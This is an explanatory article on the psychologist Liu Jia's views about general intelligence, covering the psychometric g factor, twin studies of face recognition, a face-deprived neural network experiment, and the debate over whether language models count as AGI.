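# Liu Jia on general intelligence, the g factor and what counts as AGI

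## What is the g factor, and why does a psychologist bring it to AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-like breadth of ability, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning long before electronic computers existed. In psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits with tests, the term usually refers to the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for what scores on different mental tests have in common across a population. Liu Jia (刘嘉), a cognitive neuroscientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published on human intelligence and on artificial neural networks, and his account of AGI draws on both.

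Liu was born in 1972 and studied psychology at Peking University, with a minor in electronics, then took a master's degree there in cognitive psychology. According to Tsinghua University's Chinese staff page, he did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at MIT under Nancy Kanwisher from 1997 to 2002, became a professor at Beijing Normal University in 2005 and took a chair at Tsinghua in 2020. He now heads Tsinghua's Department of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences and is a chief scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He was also chief scientific adviser for the first six seasons of *The Brain* (最强大脑), a Chinese television contest in feats of memory and recognition.

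In July 2026 Liu wrote 32 × 56 × 83 on a sheet of paper and asked a visiting reporter how fast a person could work it out. He remarked that a calculator would already have finished, then asked whether the reporter thought a calculator had intelligence, or a great many calculators. The scene opens NetEase's *大学要么凋亡，要么革命，清华顶流教授这样说* (2026), a profile by the magazine China Newsweek. In the journalist's paraphrase, Liu sees psychology's part in AI as a return. A neuroscientist and a logician devised the first artificial neuron, a psychologist built the early neural network called the perceptron, and Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, leading figures in deep learning and reinforcement learning, both took first degrees in psychology. An English-language profile from Tsinghua University (2021) describes a plan by Liu's laboratory to open the "black boxes" of AI with neuroscientists' tools, such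 as recordings from single units and deliberate lesions. This history gives a psychologist good reason to study neural networks, but it does not settle whether a concept built for comparing people fits a machine.

Liu worked with that concept well before language models. *智力的遗传基础及其研究方法* (Tong, Zhen and colleagues, 2008), a review of the genetics of intelligence with Liu as corresponding author, notes that abilities such as reasoning, memory and problem solving correlate moderately. It calls their common core "general cognitive ability" (一般认知能力), or simply intelligence.

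### Spearman's two factors

The idea of a common core goes back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, by the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904). Spearman tested how finely 123 children and adults could distinguish tones, lights or weights. He also gathered estimates of intelligence from school examinations, teachers and, in one village, the oldest child, whom he asked about her companions' common sense. He then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

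A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At a preparatory school, Spearman found positive correlations between every pair of measures, from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It has held up for more than a century, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology.

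Spearman explained the pattern with what became known as the two-factor theory. Each score reflects g, which all the tests share, plus something specific to the test. If all scores are on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

score on test *i* = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

where sᵢ is the specific part and λᵢ is the factor loading, the strength of the relation between the test and the factor. The specific parts are unrelated to one another and to g, so two tests can correlate only through g. Their correlation is the product of their loadings.

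Three tests, of reasoning, vocabulary and memory, might have loadings on g of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Reasoning and vocabulary would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, reasoning and memory at 0.48, and vocabulary and memory at 0.42. A researcher sees only these correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. The product of the two correlations that involve reasoning, 0.56 × 0.48, contains the reasoning loading twice and the other two loadings once each. Dividing by the third correlation, 0.42, cancels the other two loadings, so the reasoning loading is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8. The same steps recover 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or differences in scores, on that test that g explains.

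| Test | Loading on g | Variance due to g | Variance specific to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 49% | 51% |
| Memory | 0.6 | 36% | 64% |

Averaged over the three tests, g explains 49.7% of the variance. This is realistic, because *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) gives 40–60% as the usual range for intelligence tests.

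Three tests are too few to check the one-factor theory, because almost any three positive correlations will yield three loadings. A fourth test makes a check possible. Suppose its loading is 0.5, so that it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If a single factor explains the correlations, then splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations must give the same product for every split. It does here, since 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168. The same check on Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics gives 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

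Spearman himself found results that a single factor didn't fully explain. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped only about 74% with what two French exercises had in common, and the remaining 26% was specific to Latin or to French. He also left the nature of g open, writing of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and thought his law needed much broader evidence.

### Layers of ability

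Later psychologists found many such clusters of similar tests, whose scores correlate more strongly than g can explain. The most widely used classification of them is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in layers. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) describes the usual version, which has more than 80 narrow skills at the bottom, such as deduction or knowledge of words, about eight broad abilities above them, and g on top. The number of broad abilities varies, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) puts it at 17.

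Two of the broad abilities matter most for AI. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems without relying on previously learned information or habits. Comprehension-knowledge is the ability to understand and use what a person has learned from schooling, experience and culture. A puzzle made of unfamiliar shapes tests mainly fluid reasoning, and a vocabulary test mainly comprehension-knowledge. The two are harder to tell apart in a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A problem that is new to most people may closely resemble one in the model's training text.

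John Horn and John Carroll agreed less than the theory's joint name suggests. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and both men came to dislike what it implied. Horn rejected g as a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no real ability. Carroll defended it and thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both men, separates *psychometric g*, the factor that a computer extracts from test scores, from *theoretical g*, the unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but theoretical g is still a hypothesis.

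### The same correlations without a general ability

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares the g model with two other explanations of the positive manifold, neither of which involves a general ability.

One is the sampling model, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. In this model, any mental test uses many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose the mind consists of 100 independent processes of equal weight, and the three tests in the worked example above use 64, 49 and 36 of them, picked at random. The first two tests will then share about 31 processes, and their correlation will be roughly 31 / √(64 × 49), or 0.56. The other two correlations are about 0.48 and 0.42. These match the correlations in the earlier example, so a factor analysis would again report loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although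 the model has no process that every test must use.

In the other explanation, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to pick up words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ (summed over every ability *j* other than *i*)

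Here xᵢ is a person's level in ability *i*, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is a ceiling that depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts the growth of ability *i*. The first term on the right gives ordinary growth that levels off near the ceiling, and the second adds the boost from other abilities. In the simulations, a person's ceilings for different abilities are uncorrelated, so nobody starts out with a general advantage. Positive correlations still appear as the abilities develop. When every interaction has the same strength, the model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

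Test scores from a single occasion therefore cannot settle the dispute, so researchers argue from other evidence. Critics of the sampling model, among them Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on g and that brain damage can destroy one ability while sparing the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues question how robust those observations are. Gilles Gignac challenged mutualism by arguing that the g factor is already stable at age three, before abilities have had much time to reinforce each other. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal. Critics of g itself complain that a century of research has produced no agreement on what it is or how it works in the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues allow that several of these mechanisms may operate together.

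They use temperature and an economic index to illustrate two possible views of g. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, whereas an index only summarises an economy, and a rise in it does not make companies prosper. If g is like temperature, raising it would raise performance everywhere. If it is like an index, only the separate abilities and the links between them can be improved.

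### What g leaves out

The g factor summarizes how people differ, so we can learn little from it about what people can do. If everyone in a population had exactly the same abilities, they might all be able to talk, plan a journey and learn a trade, but their true scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations and no g factor to extract. Researchers also cannot extract a factor from the results of one person or one machine, so those who look for g in AI have to test many models.

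A single factor in the scores also does not imply a single module in the brain. In 1981 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the related charge that psychologists had treated a statistical factor as though it were a thing inside the head, as summarised in Lancaster University's *g* (2019). The review by Tong and colleagues gives no support to the idea of such a module. It reports that very many genes influence intelligence, each accounting for less than 0.5% of the variation, and that genes, brain regions and mental processes do not match up one to one.

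A person's abilities can also be very uneven even when the average correlation between abilities is high. Haier stresses in *The Neuroscience of Intelligence* (2023) that the positive manifold holds for populations but may not hold for a particular person. His examples include Kim Peek, who could recall facts on request from the thousands of books he had read, but had a low IQ and could not care for himself. Specialised abilities, such as face recognition (the subject of Liu's doctoral thesis), also vary at least partly independently of g.

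### Three meanings of "general" in AGI

AI researchers adopted the word "general" without settling which part of this they meant. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that their debate has mostly not drawn on research on human intelligence, which already had a definition. The word now has at least three meanings in AI.

"General" most often means breadth of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a checklist of abilities to test. "General" can also mean a common factor, as it does in psychometrics, or the ability to learn new things. Haier quotes a definition, widely accepted among intelligence researchers, that includes the capacity to "learn quickly and learn from experience" and explicitly excludes mere book learning.

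Writers easily shift from one meaning of general intelligence to another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), for instance, uses the human g factor as background and treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain. A g factor does not guarantee that breadth, because a group of weak systems would show a strong common factor if some were slightly less weak than others at everything. Breadth is also distinct from the ability to learn. An infant can do very little but can learn a great deal. A large enough collection of Liu's calculators, with a device for every known task, would have breadth, but none of the devices could learn a task that its makers had left out.

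## What does Liu Jia mean by "general" intelligence?

Chinese has different words for two of these meanings. In 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, "general" is 通用, meaning fit for every use. In 一般认知能力 ("general cognitive ability"), the term in the 2008 review, it is 一般, which here means common to many abilities. Liu has used both terms, but there is no known passage in which he defines AGI by the g factor or contrasts general with specialised intelligence in AI. Any definition that ties his AGI to g is therefore someone else's inference. When Niu Fulian and Wang Qiang of the Tencent Research Institute interviewed him about AGI in September 2023, he talked about brains, models, evolution and schooling without mentioning g.

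Liu also approaches the question by studying a specialised ability. In two studies, he investigated where face recognition comes from. His Tsinghua staff page lists his fields as visual intelligence and the cognitive and neural basis of AI.

### An inherited talent for faces

Geneticists have commonly explained g by "generalist genes", which affect many mental abilities at once. If they are right, a person who struggles with algebra, for example, may also have trouble with a foreign language (Scientific American, *In the Swiss Army knife of the brain*). Liu, his former supervisor Nancy Kanwisher and their colleagues looked instead for "specialist genes", which affect a single ability, in *Heritability of the Specific Cognitive Ability of Face Perception* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2010).

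The study compared twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in some ability, genes probably contribute to it. Zhu and colleagues used three measures of face perception:

- how well a person recognises faces in particular
- the inversion effect, which is how much harder it becomes to recognise a face when the picture is upside down
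- the composite-face effect, which is how much the bottom half of one person's face interferes with recognising the top half of another's when the two are joined

The last two effects arise because people tend to see a face as a whole rather than as a set of parts. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all three measures. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the inherited part was specific to face processing, and that neither IQ nor a general habit of attending to whole shapes could explain it.

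Quoted in Live Science's *Ability to Recognize Faces Is Inherited*, Liu called the result the first evidence for the modularity hypothesis and credited specialist rather than generalist genes. In the article's paraphrase of the researchers, the mind under this hypothesis is like a Swiss Army knife, a general-purpose tool made up of special-purpose devices. This is the closest Liu is known to have come to contrasting general with specialised intelligence, and he was talking about human genes.

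A second twin study, by Wilmer and colleagues, shows how researchers get from such comparisons to an estimate. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* gives its results for the Cambridge Face Memory Test. Scores correlated at 0.70 in 164 pairs of identical twins and at 0.29 in 125 pairs of fraternal twins. In the simplest model, with A for the share of the differences due to genes and C for the share due to a common family environment,

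identical twins: A + C = 0.70

fraternal twins: A/2 + C = 0.29

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A/2 = 0.41, so A is 0.82 and C is −0.12. These values are impossible, because a share cannot be negative and genes cannot explain more than all of the resemblance between identical twins. The sensible reading is that A is around 0.7 and the family environment contributed little or nothing.

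High heritability is a problem for g only when combined with a low correlation with IQ, since IQ is heritable too. The 2014 review *Face recognition* reports an average correlation of 0.01 between this same face test and IQ across the available studies. If an IQ test has a loading of 0.9 on g, Spearman's model puts the face test's loading at about 0.01. g then explains roughly a hundredth of one per cent of the differences in face recognition, compared with 64% of the differences in reasoning in the worked example above. Poor measurement doesn't explain the low correlation, because the face test is as reliable for its length as the most widely used IQ test. Nor does the face test simply measure good memory, since it shares only 3% of its variation with memory for pairs of words and 7% with memory for abstract art.

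Spearman's formula always had room for a part of each score that g does not explain. Face recognition shows that this part can include inherited talent as well as practice, schooling and luck. Behavioural geneticists had usually found more specific abilities to be less heritable, which gave them some grounds for thinking that inherited talent was mostly general, but face recognition is an exception. This is compatible with g, which still summarises the abilities that do correlate, and Zhu and colleagues left open which other talents might be inherited separately. But a person's g is almost no guide to whether she will recognise a neighbour in the street. Similarly, anyone who tested an AI system only on tasks with high g loadings could miss abilities that people use every day.

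### A face module in a network that had seen no faces

Liu's later work on artificial networks casts doubt on the idea that if a talent is heritable, genes must contain a plan for it. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), with Liu as senior author, trained a network to recognise objects without showing it any faces. They began with a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs. Software and two human raters looked for faces of people or other primates, including cartoons and sculptures, and the team removed every picture in which either rater saw one. That left 662,619 training pictures in 736 categories. The network was AlexNet, a well-known design that passes an image through successive layers of filters, and the team compared it with a normally trained AlexNet.

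| | Normal network | Network deprived of faces |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in telling faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy in telling 133 people apart (chance is 0.75%) | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Filters that respond most to faces | 4 | 2 |
| Their response to faces, relative to the next-best category | 3.63 times | 1.29 times |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | Yes | No |

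The deprived network had thus developed a small, weak face module. It treated faces much like other objects, and the missing inversion effect suggests that it didn't process them as wholes. Similar filters appeared in five more deprived networks that the team trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues concluded that a specialised module can develop from general experience, without a genetic plan, and that seeing faces then sharpens it.

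The team obtained the accuracy figures by attaching a new classifier to the network and training it on faces, including 250 photographs of each of the 133 people. The experiment therefore shows that features learned from objects are good enough to tell faces apart after some further training on faces.

The evidence from animals also supports the conclusion less than the network does. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes infant macaques that saw no faces for a year because their keepers wore masks. Scans showed that they had no face regions, although their regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. Later exposure to faces never fully made up the loss. Xu and colleagues emphasise the weak and variable responses to faces that remained in these monkeys. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* poses a different challenge. It reports units that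 respond selectively to faces before a network has had any training, and training on pictures without faces made those units less selective. A face module may therefore begin in the network's layout rather than in what it learns from other objects.

None of this contradicts the twin studies, because heritability is about why people differ in an ability and the network experiment is about how any system could acquire it. Genes might make one child better at recognising faces by changing how long she looks at them, without containing a blueprint for a face module. In the experiment, a learning process that was not designed for faces produced a specialised part, which is "general" in the sense of being able to learn and has no bearing on g.

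### Size and knowledge

In the 2023 interview, Liu told Niu and Wang that the essence of intelligence as a whole may be a single word, "big" (大). He said that as a brain or a model grows, it gains functions that smaller ones lack, which he called emergence (涌现). He held that a large model will not necessarily be intelligent, but that there can be no intelligence without size. He compared this to basketball, where coaches usually pick tall players even though a tall person will not necessarily play well.

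Liu then said that human brains grew because larger brains made people better at imitating and learning. If one member of a tribe discovered how to make fire, the others would benefit only if they could learn it from him. Good learners found mates more easily and left more children, so brains tripled in size over three million years.

The second part of Liu's account is knowledge. Larger brains produce knowledge, which accumulates and, through education, makes brains better suited to it. Liu applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that even the largest model is useless without enough good text and that today's systems could not exist without the data accumulated on the internet.

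Liu uses whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, to show that size does not guarantee intelligence. But these examples raise a difficulty for the rest of his account, because knowledge cannot be all that an elephant lacks. An elephant that grows up among people still doesn't learn to read, so some difference in how elephant and human brains are built must matter too. The examples also don't test his claim that size is necessary, since only a small brain with great intelligence could refute it.

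In his other example, Liu said that if we sent a newborn back 3,000 or 5,000 years, the child would grow up no cleverer than the locals, because the structure of the brain is the same. If we went back as adults, he said, our knowledge would make us their spiritual leaders. The example is a good argument against the idea that modern people are cleverer by nature. But the adult's advantage is in what psychologists call comprehension-knowledge, and it would be little help in tracking an animal or finding water. It is also book learning, which is outside the definition of intelligence that Haier quotes. Liu uses "intelligence" more broadly, to cover both the capacity to learn and what a person has learned.

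The 2023 account resembles the view of g as something like temperature, with size as the quantity that raises performance everywhere. But Liu did not draw this parallel himself, and he was comparing species and models of different sizes, not members of one population. The account better fits the idea of general intelligence as breadth, since a large model that absorbs what people have written about every subject should become able to do many different things. Liu also thought that computers had no limit on computing power or storage, while human brains had stopped growing, which helps explain why he described the rest of the way to AGI as merely an engineering problem.

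### Structure

By 2026 he no longer thought so. The journalist who wrote the China Newsweek profile on NetEase reports his view that intelligence needs not only a large number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) but also a particular structure, modeled on the biological brain. According to the profile, Liu had considered building large models on the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and found this "absurdly wrong" (错得离谱). The journalist quotes only those last words, which could refer to the Transformer as a route to AGI or, more modestly, to his own research plan.

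The change was gradual. In a March 2025 lecture, Liu still counted Transformers among the technologies that owe much to the brain, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *What can psychology and brain science do for AI?* (2025). The summary also includes a prediction that AI built on "precise neural models from neuroscience" will reason more efficiently.

His laboratory is now trying to obtain such a model from mice. Researchers replace part of a mouse's skull with a glass window and record its neurons for three to six months while it lives in its cage. Liu told the magazine that he aims to build a digital mouse brain. The profile says a mouse has about 74 million neurons, compared with roughly 150,000 in a fruit fly and 302 in a roundworm that scientists have already simulated in detail. In 2023 Liu had ranked mice below monkeys and monkeys below people by brain size, so his choice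 of mice suggests that he doesn't consider size the main thing. He may expect researchers to learn something from the wiring of a small brain that they would not learn from a larger Transformer.

The idea that structure matters fills a gap in Liu's 2023 account more than it contradicts it. He had already said that size was not enough, his elephant example needs an explanation beyond size, and his story of the newborn works only because he assumes that ancient and modern brains have the same structure. The face-selective units in untrained networks lend the idea some independent support, since those networks had a structure but no knowledge. The later view does correct his forecast. If nobody yet knows the right structure, finding it is a scientific problem that more computing power and data may not solve. The claim that the structure has to come from a biological brain is separate, and the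 elephant example doesn't help settle it, because an elephant's brain is biological too.

The emphasis on structure also highlights another sense of "general", the ability to learn, particularly without being told what to learn. In the profile, Liu complains that large models have no inner drive to keep growing and that they learn only through outside instructions and algorithms. He expects the next breakthrough to be in dealing with the real world. In July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *AI催生的心理、脑与认知科学专业* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI could so far innovate only by combining things, whereas people can explore the unknown.

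That is hard to measure with either of the usual approaches. The checklist in *A Definition of AGI* measures breadth. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) looks for a common factor in many models' test results and treats one as possible evidence of capabilities beyond narrow tasks. A model could do well on the checklist and belong to a population with a strong common factor without ever setting out to learn something on its own.

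## Where does Liu Jia put the threshold for AGI, and do language models reach it?

Liu does not call a language model AGI in any of his known statements, but his opinion of whether such models lead to AGI changed between 2023 and 2026.

He had changed his mind about AI before. According to the China Newsweek profile on NetEase, the best machines were still poor at recognising faces when he finished his doctorate in 2002, and for a time he thought AI would never surpass people. After deep neural networks took off in 2012, his team trained one to tell men from women. It reached 100% accuracy and showed some of the same psychological effects as people. The journalist writes that Liu then realised a new silicon-based species had appeared. His laboratory was more restrained in Tsinghua University's *Jia Liu* (2021), writing that AI could match or outperform people in "certain challenging tasks".

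These are Liu Jia's verdicts from 2022 onwards. The May 2024 verdict comes from *AI and the Future*, a listener's notes on one of his talks, so the wording may not be his.

| Date | Verdict | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Humans are still the highest intelligence in the world | Paraphrase by the China Newsweek journalist |
| November 2022 | Joining the brain to AI is a new direction for human evolution | Paraphrase by the same journalist |
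| September 2023 | ChatGPT is not yet AGI but has lit the spark, and the rest is engineering | Liu, interviewed by Niu and Wang |
| May 2024 | AGI is a new species and will at some point surpass human intelligence | A listener's notes |
| July 2026 | AGI will not be found in large models | Paraphrase by the China Newsweek journalist |

His March 2025 lecture, as Tsinghua University summarised it, offered no verdict on AGI.

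The journalist writes that Liu has "always believed" (一直相信) that AGI does not lie in large models. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interview, where he told Niu and Wang that no obstacles to AGI remained and that, on the scale of civilisation, it might arrive in a snap of the fingers. In the same profile, the journalist says Liu's views on AI have gone back and forth, so "always" is probably the journalist's interpretation.

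Liu has not given a checkable threshold for AGI, such as a task, score or rate of learning. He came closest in 2023, when he said that only AGI would deserve to be called a second cognitive revolution, because it would produce a new species. He dates the first to between 70,000 and 100,000 years ago. His evidence is that people who had long made ever finer axes and spears began to make necklaces and carve patterns in bone. He attributes this change to a new habit of reasoning by rules ("if … and … then"). By analogy, a burst of new kinds of invention could be a sign of AGI, but Liu did not propose this as a test. At other times he seems to set the threshold far above human level. According to the listener's notes, AGI may exceed the intelligence of all humanity a hundredfold, and a machine could match a well-educated adult at everything and still fall far short of that.

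### The argument of 2026

The case against large models in the China Newsweek profile has four steps, and very little of it is in Liu's own words.

1. A calculator multiplies faster than a person but is not intelligent, and a great many calculators would be no different. The journalist quotes Liu's two questions about calculators and gives his answer in paraphrase.
2. The harder an ability is, the longer it takes to evolve. Speech is at most 500,000 years old and writing about 6,000, whereas the road from single cells to human beings took nearly 3.8 billion years. The journalist writes this without attributing it to Liu, though it leads straight into his opinion of AI.
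3. Today's AI is still at the level of "solving olympiad problems" (解奥数题), and the next breakthrough has to come in dealing with the real world. This is paraphrase, apart from the phrase in quotation marks.
4. Large models have no inner "desire" (欲望) to keep growing. People have one because they die, and so instinctively want to leave something of value behind. This too is paraphrase, apart from one word.

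Bigger models with more training might acquire whatever is missing, so it doesn't yet follow that large models can't reach AGI. That conclusion also depends on Liu's belief that intelligence needs a brain-like structure.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego came to the opposite conclusion in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and conclude that current language models have it "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary at length and includes replies from other philosophers.

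Chen and his colleagues require breadth, or ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either. Since they believe "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", they weigh evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. In their view, the leading models had already met the first two. Chen bases the argument on consistency: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

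They therefore set the threshold at the level of an ordinary capable person, which explains much of their disagreement with Liu. Chen complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and a machine a hundred times cleverer than humanity would certainly be superintelligent.

The commentary also relies on judging machines as we judge each other, by behaviour rather than by looking inside. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the comments on Daily Nous that when a person answers well, we have good reason to think that a brain like ours produced the answer, but we have no such reason with a computer. He compares it to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. This is a fair reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person,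 but not to ignore the evidence however much of it there is, since we can test a machine more closely if we are suspicious.

### Many calculators

Chen and his colleagues use the same example as Liu and agree that a single pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. They disagree with Liu about systems that do many things.

The analogy of a roomful of calculators is a poor description of how a language model works. The calculators all do the same thing, and if their owner added a device for translation and another for chess, none of the devices could use the others' abilities. A language model translates, writes programs and explains proofs with one set of parameters, without a part built for each job. It can also combine these abilities, for example by turning a French description of a game into working code.

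Maudlin has a stronger version of it. A table that listed a good reply to every possible typed question would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so good answers alone cannot be what intelligence consists of. The logic is right, but the table would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants that the table could not exist and thinks this irrelevant, but it matters for judging real machines. A model that fits in a data centre can't have stored an answer to every question, so if it does well on questions that are really new, it must be working something out.

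The analogy is also hard to reconcile with Liu's own 2023 account of emergence. A single neuron is no more intelligent than a calculator. If enough neurons can make a mind, we can't tell whether a machine has one from the fact that its parts are simple calculators. Liu can reply that what matters is how the parts connect, but then his argument depends on his claim about structure, and the calculator analogy adds nothing to it.

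### Old abilities and young ones

The argument from evolution resembles Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like one-year-olds. His observation has held up well, but the profile's explanation is more doubtful.

The two figures measure different things. Half a million years is the age of speech alone, whereas 3.8 billion years is the whole history of life up to human beings. Speech needed that history too, because ears, lungs, memory and a social life all had to come first. The time an ability took to evolve also depends on when it became useful, not just on how hard it is, and evolution was not selecting for grammar in earlier animals such as fish.

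The order in which machines have acquired abilities doesn't quite fit the profile's reasoning either, which implies that older abilities should be harder for machines. Recognising faces is far older than language, since monkeys do it, so it should have been the harder of the two. Yet Liu's own team had a network that classified people by sex perfectly, and other networks were good at recognising objects, years before any machine could hold a decent conversation.

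The amount of available training data may explain the order better. People have put billions of photographs and pages of text online, but there is no comparable record of what a hand feels as it picks up a full cup. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Liu is a chief scientist, told reporters that he expects wearable sensors and brain recordings to supply the core data for training robots (智东西, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026). If he is right, movement is hard for machines partly because nobody has recorded it on that scale, and those recordings could be collected much faster than movement evolved.

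Liu's laboratory, Tsinghua University's *AI of Brain Cognition Center*, makes a more modest evolutionary argument. It describes nervous systems as the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, optimised for survival in natural environments. That is a good reason to look for ideas in brains, but it doesn't imply that whatever evolved late is easy, or that brains are the only place to look.

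### A body and a drive

Liu's two remaining criteria, dealing with the real world and wanting to grow, match two objections that Chen and his colleagues answer directly.

They accuse critics who say intelligence requires a body of a bias towards the human case. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the same goes for a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him any less intelligent.

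Two replies on Daily Nous criticize this argument. Daniel Story notes that the commentary's opening definition was based on what humans can do, some of which involves controlling a body, so it is odd to dismiss that requirement later as bias. Will Conner thinks the examples miss the concern, which is less about having limbs than about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking could adapt in this way, and he had also walked, played and handled things for two decades before he fell ill. His case shows that a person can keep a powerful intellect without much movement, but not that a mind could develop without any contact with the world.

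Liu seems interested in that second question. According to *AI and the Future*, he used the film *Finch* in the 2024 talk to argue that a robot may know every fact and still not truly understand until it has experienced things first-hand. Chen and his colleagues set a lower bar, under which a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. A written question can test that, but a machine could pass such a test and still drop the cup, so the two sides would need to agree whether they require knowledge of the world or skill in acting in it.

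Chen and his colleagues concede that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". Even agents that write software on their own usually start only when a user gives them a task. But Chen and his colleagues think autonomy is separate from intelligence, though it matters for moral responsibility. They compare a system that acts only when prompted to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

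Conner thinks this is too hasty, because a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in new situations. Some researchers include this ability in their definition of AGI. Liu Wei (2024), in *通用人工智能的现实困境*, gives AGI three basic features: it can carry out an unlimited range of tasks, it finds tasks for itself, and its own values drive it. By that definition, a purely reactive system is not AGI, however good its answers are.

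Ordinary usage in psychology supports counting the Oracle as intelligent. A brilliant student who becomes depressed may stop wanting to learn anything, and we would say she had lost her motivation, not her intelligence. The definition of intelligence that Haier quotes includes learning quickly and learning from experience, but not wanting to learn. Drive still matters to how intelligence develops, since a child who never explored would learn little. For a language model, engineers replace that exploration by choosing what it trains on.

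Liu's phrase about continuing to grow does, however, imply an ability to keep learning. A system whose parameters stay fixed after training can't build up skill over years of work as a person does, whatever it wants. Learning is part of intelligence on almost any account. The ability to keep learning would be a better criterion than desire, and researchers could measure it.

The appeal to death is the weakest part of Liu's argument. In 2023 Liu listed unlimited lifespan among AI's four natural advantages over people, because a genius like Einstein dies, while a computer's broken parts can be replaced. In 2026 Liu described mortality as the source of the drive that AI lacks. Both claims could be true, but mice explore their surroundings without any thought of a legacy, so a fear of leaving nothing behind can't drive learning in general.

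### Beyond olympiad problems

Liu describes AI as stuck at olympiad problems, but the evidence Chen and his colleagues had cited in February was broader. An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. The second tier defined by Chen's group also requires doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and according to Johnson, the group held that the leading models had met it.

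Solving an open problem is stronger evidence than an olympiad medal, because there is no known answer that a machine could have learned in training. It also makes Liu's remark in July that AI can innovate only by combining things harder to defend, because if a new proof is merely a combination of known ideas, so is much of human mathematics.

Success in mathematics weakens the rest of Liu's argument much less. Proving a theorem requires no contact with the physical world, and people usually choose the problem. Such success even slightly strengthens the evolutionary premise, which implies that research mathematics, being younger than writing, should be among the easiest things for a machine to master.

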